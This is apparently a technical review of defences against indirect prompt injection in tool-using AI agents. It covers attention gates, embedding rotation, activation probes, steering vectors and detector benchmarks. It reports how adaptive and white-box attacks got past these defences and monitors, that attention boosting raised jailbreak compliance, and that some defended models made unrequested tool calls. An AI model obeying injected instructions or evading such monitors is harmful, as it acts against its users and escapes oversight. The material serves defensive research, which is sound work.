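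Guardieiro and colleagues model instruction following as a competition between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the text. If *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply at some step, the boost multiplies the force needed to override the instruction by about (*m*e^*B* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*). With one rule on each side and e^*B* = 10, that factor is 11/2, or 5.5. They also predict that a large *B* suppresses details that the task requires. The same problem appeared with SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. At a high setting, a model asked to define art in a sad tone produced the tone but not the definition.

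On Llama 3 8B, InstABoost raised the success rate from 86.0% to 92.5% for adopting a persona and from 69.3% to 88.0% for expressing an emotion. It made no real difference to toxicity or question answering. On jailbreaking tasks, where success apparently means complying with requests the model normally refuses, it raised the success rate from 0% to 59.4%. The boost strengthens whatever text the application labels as the instruction, harmful or not. None of the 15 tasks involves tools or injected text.

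More attention to a defensive instruction does not reliably improve protection. In a study of automatic grading, *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), three warnings to the model all reduced attention to an injected order, but they differed greatly in how well they kept the model from following it. Position and framing also seemed to matter.

### Finding the order and deleting it

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, use the model's attention weights to locate injected text, without changing the weights. Their system, Rennervate, lets the model begin its answer and records the attention weights from up to 32 answer tokens to each data token, in every head of every layer. A separate network with fewer than a million parameters then classifies each data token as injected or clean. The system averages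 the results over neighbouring tokens, counts a run of more than five suspicious tokens as an attack, and deletes the suspicious tokens.

In tests on five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, attack success fell from between 61% and 86% to 0.2% or less. Against two automated attacks that adapt to the target, it fell from at least 94% to no more than 2% on four of the models, but only to 19% and 9% on Llama 3 8B. Deletion preserved answer quality fairly well on most tasks but not on grammar correction, where a judge preferred the answer based on the text left after deletion to the answer based on the original text without the injection only 2% to 17% of the time (50% would mean no loss). Zhong and colleagues explain that fragments of the injected text sometimes survive, and that a single wrongly classified token can spoil a task that needs exact wording.

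All five models are old, and none of them calls a tool in these tests. Deletion is also unsuited to delegated authority, as is the removal step in the Preamble patent. *ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents and avoids deletion. It checks for signs that the model's attention is focused too strongly on injected text, then steers that attention so that the agent can continue its task.

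### A gate for every head

All of these methods either treat every head alike or must first detect an attack. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use training to set how much each head can attend to untrusted text. The application assigns every token to one of three channels. The trusted channel contains the system message, the user's request and everything the model writes. The untrusted channel contains tool outputs, and the third contains the chat template's markers.

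Each head has a gate for every pair of channels. If the current token is in channel *c* and an earlier token *j* is in channel *c*ⱼ, the head gives token *j* the weight

*a*ⱼ = exp( *q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d* + log σ(*g*[*c*, *c*ⱼ]) ) / Σₘ exp( *q*·*k*ₘ / √*d* + log σ(*g*[*c*, *c*ₘ]) ).

Here *g* is a table of trainable numbers, and σ is the function from SecAlign's loss that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since exp(log σ(*g*)) equals σ(*g*), the gate multiplies the token's share by σ(*g*) before the head scales the shares.

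Suppose a head gives equal scores to one token from the user's request and one from the stranger's email. Without gates, each gets half the attention. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request token gets 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and the email token gets 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.09. InstABoost gave the same weights in the example with *B* = log 10, and gates of 0.5 and 0.05 would too, because only the ratio between the tokens matters. The value of σ never reaches 0, so a gate can make the email's influence very small but cannot remove it.

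The gates also apply when the current token is a template marker or part of the email. This is useful because information can travel in two steps, first from the email to a marker and then from the marker to the model's answer. Each head has nine gates, one for each combination of the current token's three possible channels and the earlier token's three. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the method trains 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 numbers. On the same model, Meta SecAlign trains 349 million, and ASIDE would train all 70 billion.

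OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B needs slightly more gates per head because its heads can place weight on a "sink", which stands for no token and acts as a fourth channel for earlier tokens. With 24 layers, 64 heads per layer and 12 gates per head, the model needs 24 × 64 × 12 = 18,432 gates.

Training leaves the model's own weights frozen. Shilov and colleagues use the preference pairs and DPO loss from Meta SecAlign, which reward the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the injected one. All gates start at the same value, so before training they have no effect. Even after training, Llama would process a text exactly as before if all the tokens belonged to one channel. Real conversations always include template markers, so small differences can occur in practice.

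### Attacks that learn from the target

Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with Meta SecAlign and ASIDE. For Llama, they used the released Meta SecAlign model. For GPT-OSS-20B, they trained their own version of Meta SecAlign on the same data as the gates.

The fixed attacks in InjecAgent succeeded in none of 100 test cases against any of the three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, with or without a defence, at its medium reasoning setting. RL-Hammer, a black-box method in which an attacking model learns from the target's responses, gave very different results. The table shows the highest success rate any trained attacker reached on the 100 cases.

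| Target | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gates did far better than SecAlign in every row, though 36% is still a high attack success rate for an assistant that can move money. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, also reached 36% against it.

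The 10% figure may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. An attacking model learns from its successes, and at the medium setting the one trained against the gates succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the one trained against SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first had too little to learn from. The attacker that reached 10% had trained against SecAlign. A training method that works better when successes are rare might produce a stronger attacker.

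White-box attacks, which use the model's weights, were much more successful. Shilov and colleagues had an AI system adapt Claudini, an existing attack method, to the gates. They measured how much computation it needed to succeed in half of the test cases. On AgentDojo it needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per case against the gates and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against SecAlign or the undefended model. On InjecAgent the figures were 3.0 × 10¹⁶ and 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶. The gates thus roughly tripled the computation the attack needed.

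That is a modest obstacle, since one modern data-centre GPU can perform 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in minutes. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the attack succeeded in 90% of the InjecAgent cases against the gates, compared with 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. On Llama, the researchers had the resources to test only 20 cases, which is too few to rank the two defences. The attack succeeded in 12 of them with no defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates.

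### Worked examples and later turns

A defence can also worsen a model's performance when there is no untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues tested this with standard exams, marking all the text as trusted. When the prompt contained only the question, all the defended models performed about as well as the originals. The table shows the results when the prompt included worked examples before the question, a common format called few-shot prompting.

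| Model | GSM8K, 1 example | MMLU, 5 examples | MMLU-Pro, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.6% | 82.3% | 68.3% |
| with SecAlign | 70.9% | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| with ASIDE | 93.2% | 74.1% | 52.1% |
| with gates | 92.3% | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 82.8% | 56.3% |
| with SecAlign | 2.0% | 28.4% | 16.1% |
| with gates | 93.2% | 82.4% | 54.8% |

SecAlign scored 2.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the actual question, not because it had forgotten how to calculate. When the researchers put each example in a separate turn of the conversation, as Meta SecAlign's developers had done, the model's MMLU score recovered from 28.4% to 81.7%.

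SecAlign had similar trouble in conversations with several turns. In a test with 100 conversations of three unrelated tasks each, the original Llama and the version with gates completed nearly all the tasks. SecAlign completed only 43% of the second tasks when the second turn included untrusted data. When the untrusted data was in the first turn, it completed 71% of the second tasks and 82% of the third, although those later turns contained nothing untrusted. In one conversation, the user first asked for a video title and then asked how long it takes to become an accountant. SecAlign responded with titles for a video about becoming an accountant.

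SecAlign and the gates were trained on much the same single exchanges, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Shilov and colleagues argue that SecAlign changes enough of the model for it to learn accidental features of the training data, whereas the gates can only redirect attention. This seems plausible and fits the position shortcuts that Wang, Jiang and colleagues had found in other trained models. More varied training data might well fix much of SecAlign's problem, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge.

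### What the gates cost an agent

The defences' drawbacks are clearest on the benchmarks with tool calls. For GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues trained several versions of each defence with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. The table includes a milder and a stronger version of both SecAlign and the gates. Utility is measured on tasks with no attack, and the attacks are fixed.

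| GPT-OSS-20B | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success | WASP utility | WASP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.3% | 23.8% | 58.3% | 38.2% | 56.2% | 10.2% |
| SecAlign, milder | 60.0% | 2.2% | 55.0% | 13.6% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| SecAlign, stronger | 30.5% | 1.3% | 51.7% | 4.6% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| ASIDE | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
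| Gates, milder | 65.3% | 3.4% | 55.0% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 1.2% |
| Gates, stronger | 63.2% | 1.1% | 41.7% | 0.9% | 41.6% | 0.2% |

The milder gates offer the best compromise, with almost no loss of utility. The headline results for GPT-OSS-20B, however, come from the stronger version, which resists attacks best but loses about 15 points of utility on WASP and 17 on AgentDyn.

Llama's results were mixed as well.

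| Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn utility | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP utility | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP attack success | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| LLMail-Inject attack success | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

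On AgentDyn, the gates reduced utility, the share of tasks the model completed, from 33.7% to 18.3%. The gates may weaken the helpful instructions that Li and colleagues built into every task as well as the malicious ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in data, yet its utility rose.

The loss of utility may also depend on how the application assigns the channels. On AgentDyn, all tool output counted as untrusted. On WASP, the researchers marked fixed parts of a web page, such as buttons, as trusted and only the text that users can write as untrusted, and Llama lost just 4 points of utility. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but finer labels could be one way to reduce the loss.

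On LLMail-Inject, SecAlign called a tool in 30% of its answers even though the user asks only for a summary of some emails. These calls often had a made-up recipient and message, and sometimes the values the attacker wanted, which raised attack success from 2.1% to 12.7%. With the gates, the model called no tools in this test.

Shilov and colleagues also question the 0.5% attack success rate that Meta SecAlign's developers reported on InjecAgent. They found that with the original text format for tool calls, the model produced invalid output in 90% to 95% of 100 cases, mostly by repeating the tool call it had already made. The scoring counts invalid outputs as failed attacks. When they used Llama's normal tool-call format, attacks succeeded in 5% of cases with SecAlign and 16% without it.

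### Why ASIDE stopped calling tools

Earlier tests of ASIDE didn't involve tools, so the zeros in the table are the first sign of how it performs with them. The model with ASIDE made no successful tool call in 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks. In one task, the user asked it to carry out a to-do list on a web page. It wrote that it was fetching the list and then stopped. In another, it read a bill correctly but then wrote text resembling a tool call in its answer, so the payment never went out.

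Three of ASIDE's developers took part in the study, so a careless setup is unlikely. The researchers varied the training data, the training method and the rules for which tokens to rotate, but no version completed more than 11% of the AgentDojo tasks. The rotation appears to have caused these low scores. In a control with the same kind of light fine-tuning but no rotation, GPT-OSS-20B completed 64.2% of the tasks, compared with 8.4% when the researchers rotated the tool outputs.

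ASIDE still separated instructions from data. On SEP, the model followed 8.7% of the requests in the data, down from 71.3% for the original model. ASIDE's developers had applied it to base models that had not yet learned to call tools, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had already been fully trained with ordinary embeddings. Building the rotation in earlier, or including tool calls in the training data, might give better results. Nobody has yet shown that ASIDE works for a tool-calling assistant.

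### Two kinds of heads

The trained gates can be read directly, which is a useful property of such a small intervention. For the tokens the model writes itself, Shilov and colleagues computed

Δ = log σ(*g*[trusted, trusted]) − log σ(*g*[trusted, untrusted])

for every head. With gates of 1 and 0.1, as in the example above, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. A positive value means that training moved the head's attention away from untrusted text, and a negative value means that it moved attention towards it. Most heads had positive values, as one would expect. A minority had negative values, in both models. In Llama the largest changes were around layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, while in GPT-OSS-20B they were spread more evenly.

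In these heads, the defence increases attention to text that may contain an attack. The researchers suspected that these heads help the model notice injections. They tested this by switching off the gates on one group of heads at a time and asking GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject and flag any injected instructions.

| Active gates | Followed the order to send an email | Flagged the injection |
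|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The gates that increase attention more than doubled the detection rate on their own, which supports the researchers' suspicion and suggests that Attention Tracker may overlook useful heads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Attention Tracker selects only heads whose attention to the instruction drops during an attack.

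With all the gates active, however, the larger group of heads has the stronger effect, and the model flags 3.11% of the injections instead of 11.03%. So although the assistant is less likely to forward the bank statement, it is also less likely to warn the user that a stranger asked for it. Because the model followed fewer than 1% of the orders even without gates, this test provides little evidence about which group of heads does more to stop a strong attack.

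### One setting for all heads

Since most heads attend less to untrusted text, a simpler defence would be to weaken attention to it by the same amount in every head, without training. This is InstABoost in reverse, because lowering the scores of all other tokens has the same effect as raising those of the instruction. Shilov and colleagues tried several strengths of this reduction on GPT-OSS-20B. On AgentDojo, a moderate reduction lowered attack success from 23.8% to 11.1% and raised utility under attack from 53.6% to 60.8%.

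The next higher strength reduced attack success to 1.5% but also cut utility to 50.8%, whereas the trained gates achieved 1.1% and 59.6%. At the highest strength, attack success was below 0.4%, but the model completed only 22.6% of AgentDojo tasks and 2.7% of AgentDyn tasks. Different attention heads evidently need different settings for the model to use an email's content without following its orders.

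### Do the gates reduce role confusion?

Ye and colleagues proposed that injections succeed because the model mistakes the source of a text. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of role probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without the gates. In ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the probes often failed to recognise tool outputs as such in the original model. They did much better across the layers with the gates, and injected orders had lower Userness.

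This agrees with the role-confusion account, but it does not show that better role perception stops the attacks. The gates directly reduce the influence of the order, and the change in Userness could be a by-product. The probes may also have learned to recognise the effect of the gates instead of the role the model perceives. The researchers trained them on the model with gates, where text inside tool markers was in the untrusted channel, so the gates had already changed its activations. The instruction classifier for ASIDE had a similar weakness.

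### Where gates don't fit

Like the embedding methods, the gates depend on someone else to decide which text is trusted. They also have the same difficulty with delegated authority, where a task can require the model to follow outside instructions. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package.

The model's own output is always trusted, even when it repeats something from an untrusted email. The security tests above mostly concern orders that take effect immediately. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Meta SecAlign blocked all such orders but still carried out some meant for a later turn. It is not yet known whether gates do better.

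Some newer models cannot use the gates at all because they replace standard attention with linear attention. In its simplest form, a head with linear attention keeps a table of fixed size, *M*, and updates it after each token:

*M* ← *M* + *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ, with output *Mq*.

The contributions of all earlier tokens are already mixed together in *M* when the head applies the current query *q*. The head never computes a separate attention weight for the stranger's email, so the gate has nothing to multiply. Shilov and colleagues conclude that such models would need a different mechanism. The gates also require access to the model's internals, so a developer who can use a commercial model only through its interface would have to rely on the provider to add them.

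## Can one see inside the model that it is about to misuse a tool?

Gates and rotated embeddings change how a model works. A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and look for signs of an injected instruction in the activations and attention weights it already computes. If a monitor like this raises an alarm before the application runs the tool call, the application can block the call or ask the user.

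### Before and after the email

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, which is designed to detect "task drift", meaning any departure from the user's task caused by text the model reads.

1. The monitor gives the model the user's request alone, wrapped in a short prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Before the model writes anything, the monitor records the last token's activation, *h*₀.
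2. It does the same with the request and the outside text together, and records *h*₁.
3. It computes the difference, Δ = *h*₁ − *h*₀.
4. A linear probe turns the difference into a probability, P(injected) = σ(*w*·Δ + *b*).

Suppose activations had only two numbers and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −2. An ordinary email that shifts the activation by (0.1, 0.3) gets σ(−2.1), or about 11%. One that shifts it by (1.5, −0.8) gets σ(1.8), or about 86%. The subtraction is useful because users can ask for anything, and a request for a summary produces very different activations from a request for a translation. A probe on *h*₁ alone would have to separate the effect of the email from that of the request.

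The dataset has more than 500,000 examples. In the training set, the user asks a question about a Wikipedia paragraph or wants it summarised or translated, and half the paragraphs have an unrelated trivia question or everyday instruction inserted somewhere. None of these inserted tasks is malicious. The test set has jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks instead, some of them in longer texts. On six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was between 0.994 and 0.999.

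A probe could get such a score just by detecting a change of subject, so the researchers also inserted questions about the same paragraph. The probe still reached 0.999 on Phi-3 3.8B. It also distinguished these injected questions from the same questions written into the prose as rhetorical ones, with an AUROC of 0.997 in a late layer but only about 0.6 in early layers. On a harder private collection with long documents, several languages and synthetic emails, it scored 0.934, slightly below a commercial text classifier at 0.959. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

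TaskTracker does not predict whether the model will obey an inserted instruction. A second version measures the distance between the two activations, and that distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the inserted task. The researchers also hold that a model should never follow instructions found in data, even harmless ones, which rules out delegated authority.

### Attackers who know about the probe

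The researchers tried two ways of disguising an injection from TaskTracker, and neither worked. The public contest behind the *LLMail-Inject* benchmark was a much harder test, because contestants knew which defence they faced and got feedback on every email they submitted (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The first phase drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams.

The table shows the detectors' results. The middle column covers the scenario in which the attacker's email had to make GPT-4o mini send out a figure from another email. The last column is an average over all scenarios, counting only teams that eventually succeeded.

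| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| A language model acting as judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All defences together, including spotlighting | 16.6% | not given |

TaskTracker was harder to evade than the text classifier, but a persistent team still had a good chance of evading it. However, only 4% of the submissions that the detectors missed would have triggered the send tool, compared with 19% of those they caught.

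When the organisers later replayed the successful tool calls from the first phase, TaskTracker caught 76.1% using Phi-3, 94.9% using Phi-3.5 and 88.1% using Phi-4, with no false alarms on a set of synthetic emails. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the contestants had faced an older version and had not adapted their attacks to the newer ones. TaskTracker also used activations from these Microsoft models when the assistant was GPT-4o mini, whose own activations outsiders can't access, so it measured how one model reacted to an email that a different model was about to act on.

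The contestants couldn't see any activations either. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives the attacker full access to Qwen3-4B and to a probe on its activations. With a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the probe caught every plain injection but only 47.5% of those optimised to lower its score. The model still followed the optimised injections. A separate text classifier caught 62.5% of the plain injections and 60.0% of the optimised ones. The optimisation helped injections evade the probe but barely affected the classifier, which is a reason to use more than one kind of monitor.

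### Watching where attention goes

Attention Tracker needs no second pass through the model. It measures the distraction effect, the shift of attention that Hung and colleagues observed during attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* gives the score that the public code computes for each head:

FS = *A*(instruction) / ( *A*(instruction) + *A*(data) ),

where *A* is the total attention from the last token to that part of the text. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the user's request and 0.1 to an email, its focus score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If an injected order reverses the two, the score drops to 0.25.

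Only some heads behave this way, so the method first selects them on synthetic examples. It keeps a head if

*μ*(clean) − *k*·*s*(clean) > *μ*(attack) + *k*·*s*(attack),

where *μ* is the head's average score, *s* is its standard deviation and *k* is normally 4. When the model is in use, the monitor averages the scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues presented this as a method that needs no injection data from the application it protects.

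That holds for short texts but apparently not for agents. The average AUROC over five small, older models was 0.97 on a standard set of single prompts, 0.89 on emails from LLMail-Inject, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo itself raised the AgentDojo figure only to 0.62. In the one model examined, attention to the user's instruction rose under attack in about 42% of heads on AgentDojo, and the selection rule excludes all of them.

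A variant that gives every head its own positive or negative weight reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 when trained on other data. These figures are rough because the AgentDojo subset had only 51 samples, but they suggest that a developer would need to train the monitor on examples from the application where it will run.

### An order that is present and an order that works

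Gupta and Tembey got much better results from Attention Tracker, but only on attacks that succeeded. They used the same prompts to compare it with several other ways of reading the model's state. PIShield is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones. The exposure probe, by Dong and colleagues, predicts whether the latest tool output contains an injection. J-lens translates activations into words the model is ready to produce. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling attacks from harmless prompts.

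| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield is best at detecting attacks that would have failed anyway, possibly because the model tends not to follow instructions that it clearly represents as injections. Attention Tracker measures how much the untrusted text feeds into the answer, which is closer to the harm. All the prompts in this comparison had an explicit boundary between task and data, and none had the long, structured tool outputs of AgentDojo, which may explain why Attention Tracker did so much better here.

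Even an accurate sign that the model has registered an attack doesn't mean the model will act safely. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action.

### False alarms and shortcuts

Many probes get high scores in tests where a much cruder method would score as well. Researchers usually train them on runs that contain an attack. Moments when the model has just read an injection are the positive examples, and all other moments in the same runs are the negative ones. The positive examples therefore come at characteristic points in the conversation and follow longer tool outputs. Kale and Vishwanath (2026, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*) fitted a classifier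 to seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model or the text. On AgentDojo it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

They then tested probes on harmless cases that share these features. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection. A look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows what the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5, as medians over six open-weight models. "Matched" means that the training data also included clean twins and look-alikes as negative examples.

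| Text | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, matched | New applications, standard | New applications, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain wording | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Better training data removed most of the false alarms, but a third of the harmless instructions still set off the probe in familiar applications. Such instructions, for example a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, are very common in real inboxes. In new applications, the probe also missed more of the plainly worded attacks.

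A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a slower second check, but when attacks are rare, false alarms can trigger many such checks. Suppose 1% of a million tool outputs contain an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, at least 305,000 of them harmless. The matched probe would send 74,000. Raising the threshold reduces these numbers but lets more attacks through. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones. The standard probe caught 79% and 80%, respectively.

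A simple word-frequency classifier, which does not look inside the model, distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe when trained on the same matched data. But it was worse than the probe at catching plainly worded attacks, and with the threshold from the training applications it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications. A probe also has the advantage of reusing computation the model has already done. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

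### The decision to call a tool

These monitors all look for the injected instruction. A monitor might also be able to look for the decision that the instruction is meant to cause. Most research on how models represent that decision aims to understand or improve tool use and doesn't include tests against attacks.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. A tool call then begins with a special token, so the decision is visible in the first token of the output. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model calls the tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model answers in text. They first copied the last token's activation at layer 24 from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt. The model then called the tool every time. From 300 of the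 pairs they computed the average difference,

*μ* = average of [ *h*(write) − *h*(discuss) ],

which they call the tool-call vector. In the other 200 pairs, adding it to the activation made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

The same vector also worked in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, but less completely. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions.

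The next experiment removed parts of the prompt to find out where the tendency to call a tool comes from. The table gives the average probability that the model starts with a tool call.

| Prompt contains | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and call format | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| No call format | about 0% | about 0% |
| No tool descriptions | 95.2% | 41.1% |
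| Call format only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The text that shows how to write a tool call evidently gives the model a strong tendency to make one, as long as the request contains a task. The tool descriptions make this tendency sensitive to what the user wants. To see how a request to discuss overrides it, Gong and colleagues approximated the output of layers 20 to 23 as a sum of many learned features, each of which pushes the activation in a fixed direction. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on "write" prompts, and they mostly pushed against calling. Switching off the five strongest raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5%. So the model seems to call a tool unless something suppresses the call. Suppressing features also had the stronger effect in six other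 models from three developers.

The vector would be of limited use as an alarm because it represents whether to call a tool, not which tool or with what values. The assistant has decided to make a call whether it emails the summary to Ana or to the stranger, and there is evidence that parameter manipulation can be detected inside the model only as it writes the argument. Gong and colleagues did not test injected orders, and they warn that the same intervention could cause calls the user doesn't want.

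### When the model needs a tool and doesn't call it

The default can also be too weak. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a request needs a tool. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.999, yet the models failed to call a tool in more than 80% of the cases that needed one. Gong and colleagues used different models and prompts, and their results suggest that prompt wording can shift the default a long way.

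ASA (Activation Steering Adapter) uses the readable signal to correct the behaviour. It computes a direction *v* in the same way as the tool-call vector, by subtracting the average activation for requests that need no tool from the average for those that do. It has one such direction for all requests and one for each domain, such as coding or search. A small classifier picks the domain *d*, and a probe estimates the probability *p* that the request needs a tool. ASA then changes the activation once, before the model writes anything:

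*h*′ = *h* + *G*·*α*·( *v*(*d*) + *β*·*v*(all) ),

where *α* and *β* set the strength. *G* is +1 if *p* is above a threshold such as 0.9, −1 if *p* is below 0.1, and 0 in between. The method can therefore encourage a call, discourage one or do nothing. On a tool-use benchmark with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.18 to 0.50. It also lowered the share of requests with an unnecessary call from 15% to 5%.

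ASA is meant to make tool use reliable, and its probe estimates whether a tool is needed, not who asked for it. Reducing unnecessary calls may not prevent misuse, because an injected order can make a call look necessary. Li and Li (2026) report in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* that steering vectors can also switch a model from one tool to another on a short menu.

### Moving a decision without correcting it

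Li and Li study what happens when the model has more than two options. In their main benchmark it can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Steering the model away from a wrong action may not lead it to the right one. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise particular mistakes from the activations, added a matching vector when it detected one, and recorded which action the model then chose.

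On Phi-3.5-mini the classifier fired on 200 mistaken decisions. The intervention corrected 107 of these, changed 46 to a different mistake and left 47 as they were. The classifier also fired on 93 correct decisions, and the intervention made more than half of them (52) wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions. In one example, a model that was about to search for flights asks the user for more details instead, which is right only if the user left out something necessary, such as the departure city.

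The intervention worked better on Qwen3-8B. It moved 52 decisions away from a mistake, 38 of them to the right action, and made none of the 211 correct decisions wrong. However, the classifier had fired on only six of those 211, so the result is weak evidence about how safe the intervention is when the classifier fires by mistake. Of the three models tested under rules fixed in advance, only Qwen3-8B passed. For the other two, the samples were too small to rule out that the intervention had no net benefit.

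No injected orders were involved, but an application that acts on a monitor's alarm would have the same problem. If the application steers the assistant away from sending the bank statement, the assistant may still fail to produce the summary. If the alarm was false, the steering may stop the assistant from emailing Ana.

The study also shows that a signal readable inside the model need not cause its behaviour. The classifier recognised mistakes about equally well across the middle layers, but the effect of steering dropped sharply from one layer to another. On Mistral 7B, steering with the vector computed from the model's own mistakes gave a net gain of 12 decisions, less than the same vector reversed (19) or random vectors (29 on average).

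## Can obedience to injected text be removed while the model runs?

Steering the model as it chooses an action comes late, because it has already processed the injected order. A developer could instead steer the activations of the tool output, so that the model can still use an email's content but doesn't treat it as an instruction. This requires a direction in the activations that affects whether the model obeys, and the direction a probe uses to detect an order may not do that.

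### Reading and changing activations

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which involves finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to broad properties such as honesty. Researchers can then use the same direction to monitor the property or to change it. They often find these directions by subtracting averages, the method that also produced the tool-call vector.

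In 2024 Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, which use fine-tuning to reroute the activations that lead to harmful output, so that the model fails to complete it. A defence against injection has to target obedience to instructions from the wrong source instead, because the requested action is often harmless.

### Five steps to a direction

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that subtracts such a direction from all tool output, without changing the model's weights or using a detector. The developer has to find a direction for each model separately, in five steps.

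1. The developer builds episodes in which a tool output contains an injected order. They vary in how much authority the order claims, which action it requests and whether the user has delegated authority to the text. The software records the average activation over the order's tokens and corrects for the source text and the requested action, so that the topic doesn't influence the result.
2. At each layer, the software subtracts the average for orders the model resisted from the average for orders it followed. The result, scaled to length 1, is a candidate direction *d*.
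3. Two checks rank the candidates. Directions computed from separate parts of the data should agree, and a direction should distinguish followed from resisted orders at a level of claimed authority that was absent from the fitting data.
4. The developer tests whether the direction affects behaviour. On new attacks, subtracting it must make the model obey less often and adding it must make the model obey more often. In both cases the model must keep acting.
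5. The developer recomputes the successful direction from the full set of examples and looks for a strength that stops attacks without making the model passive.

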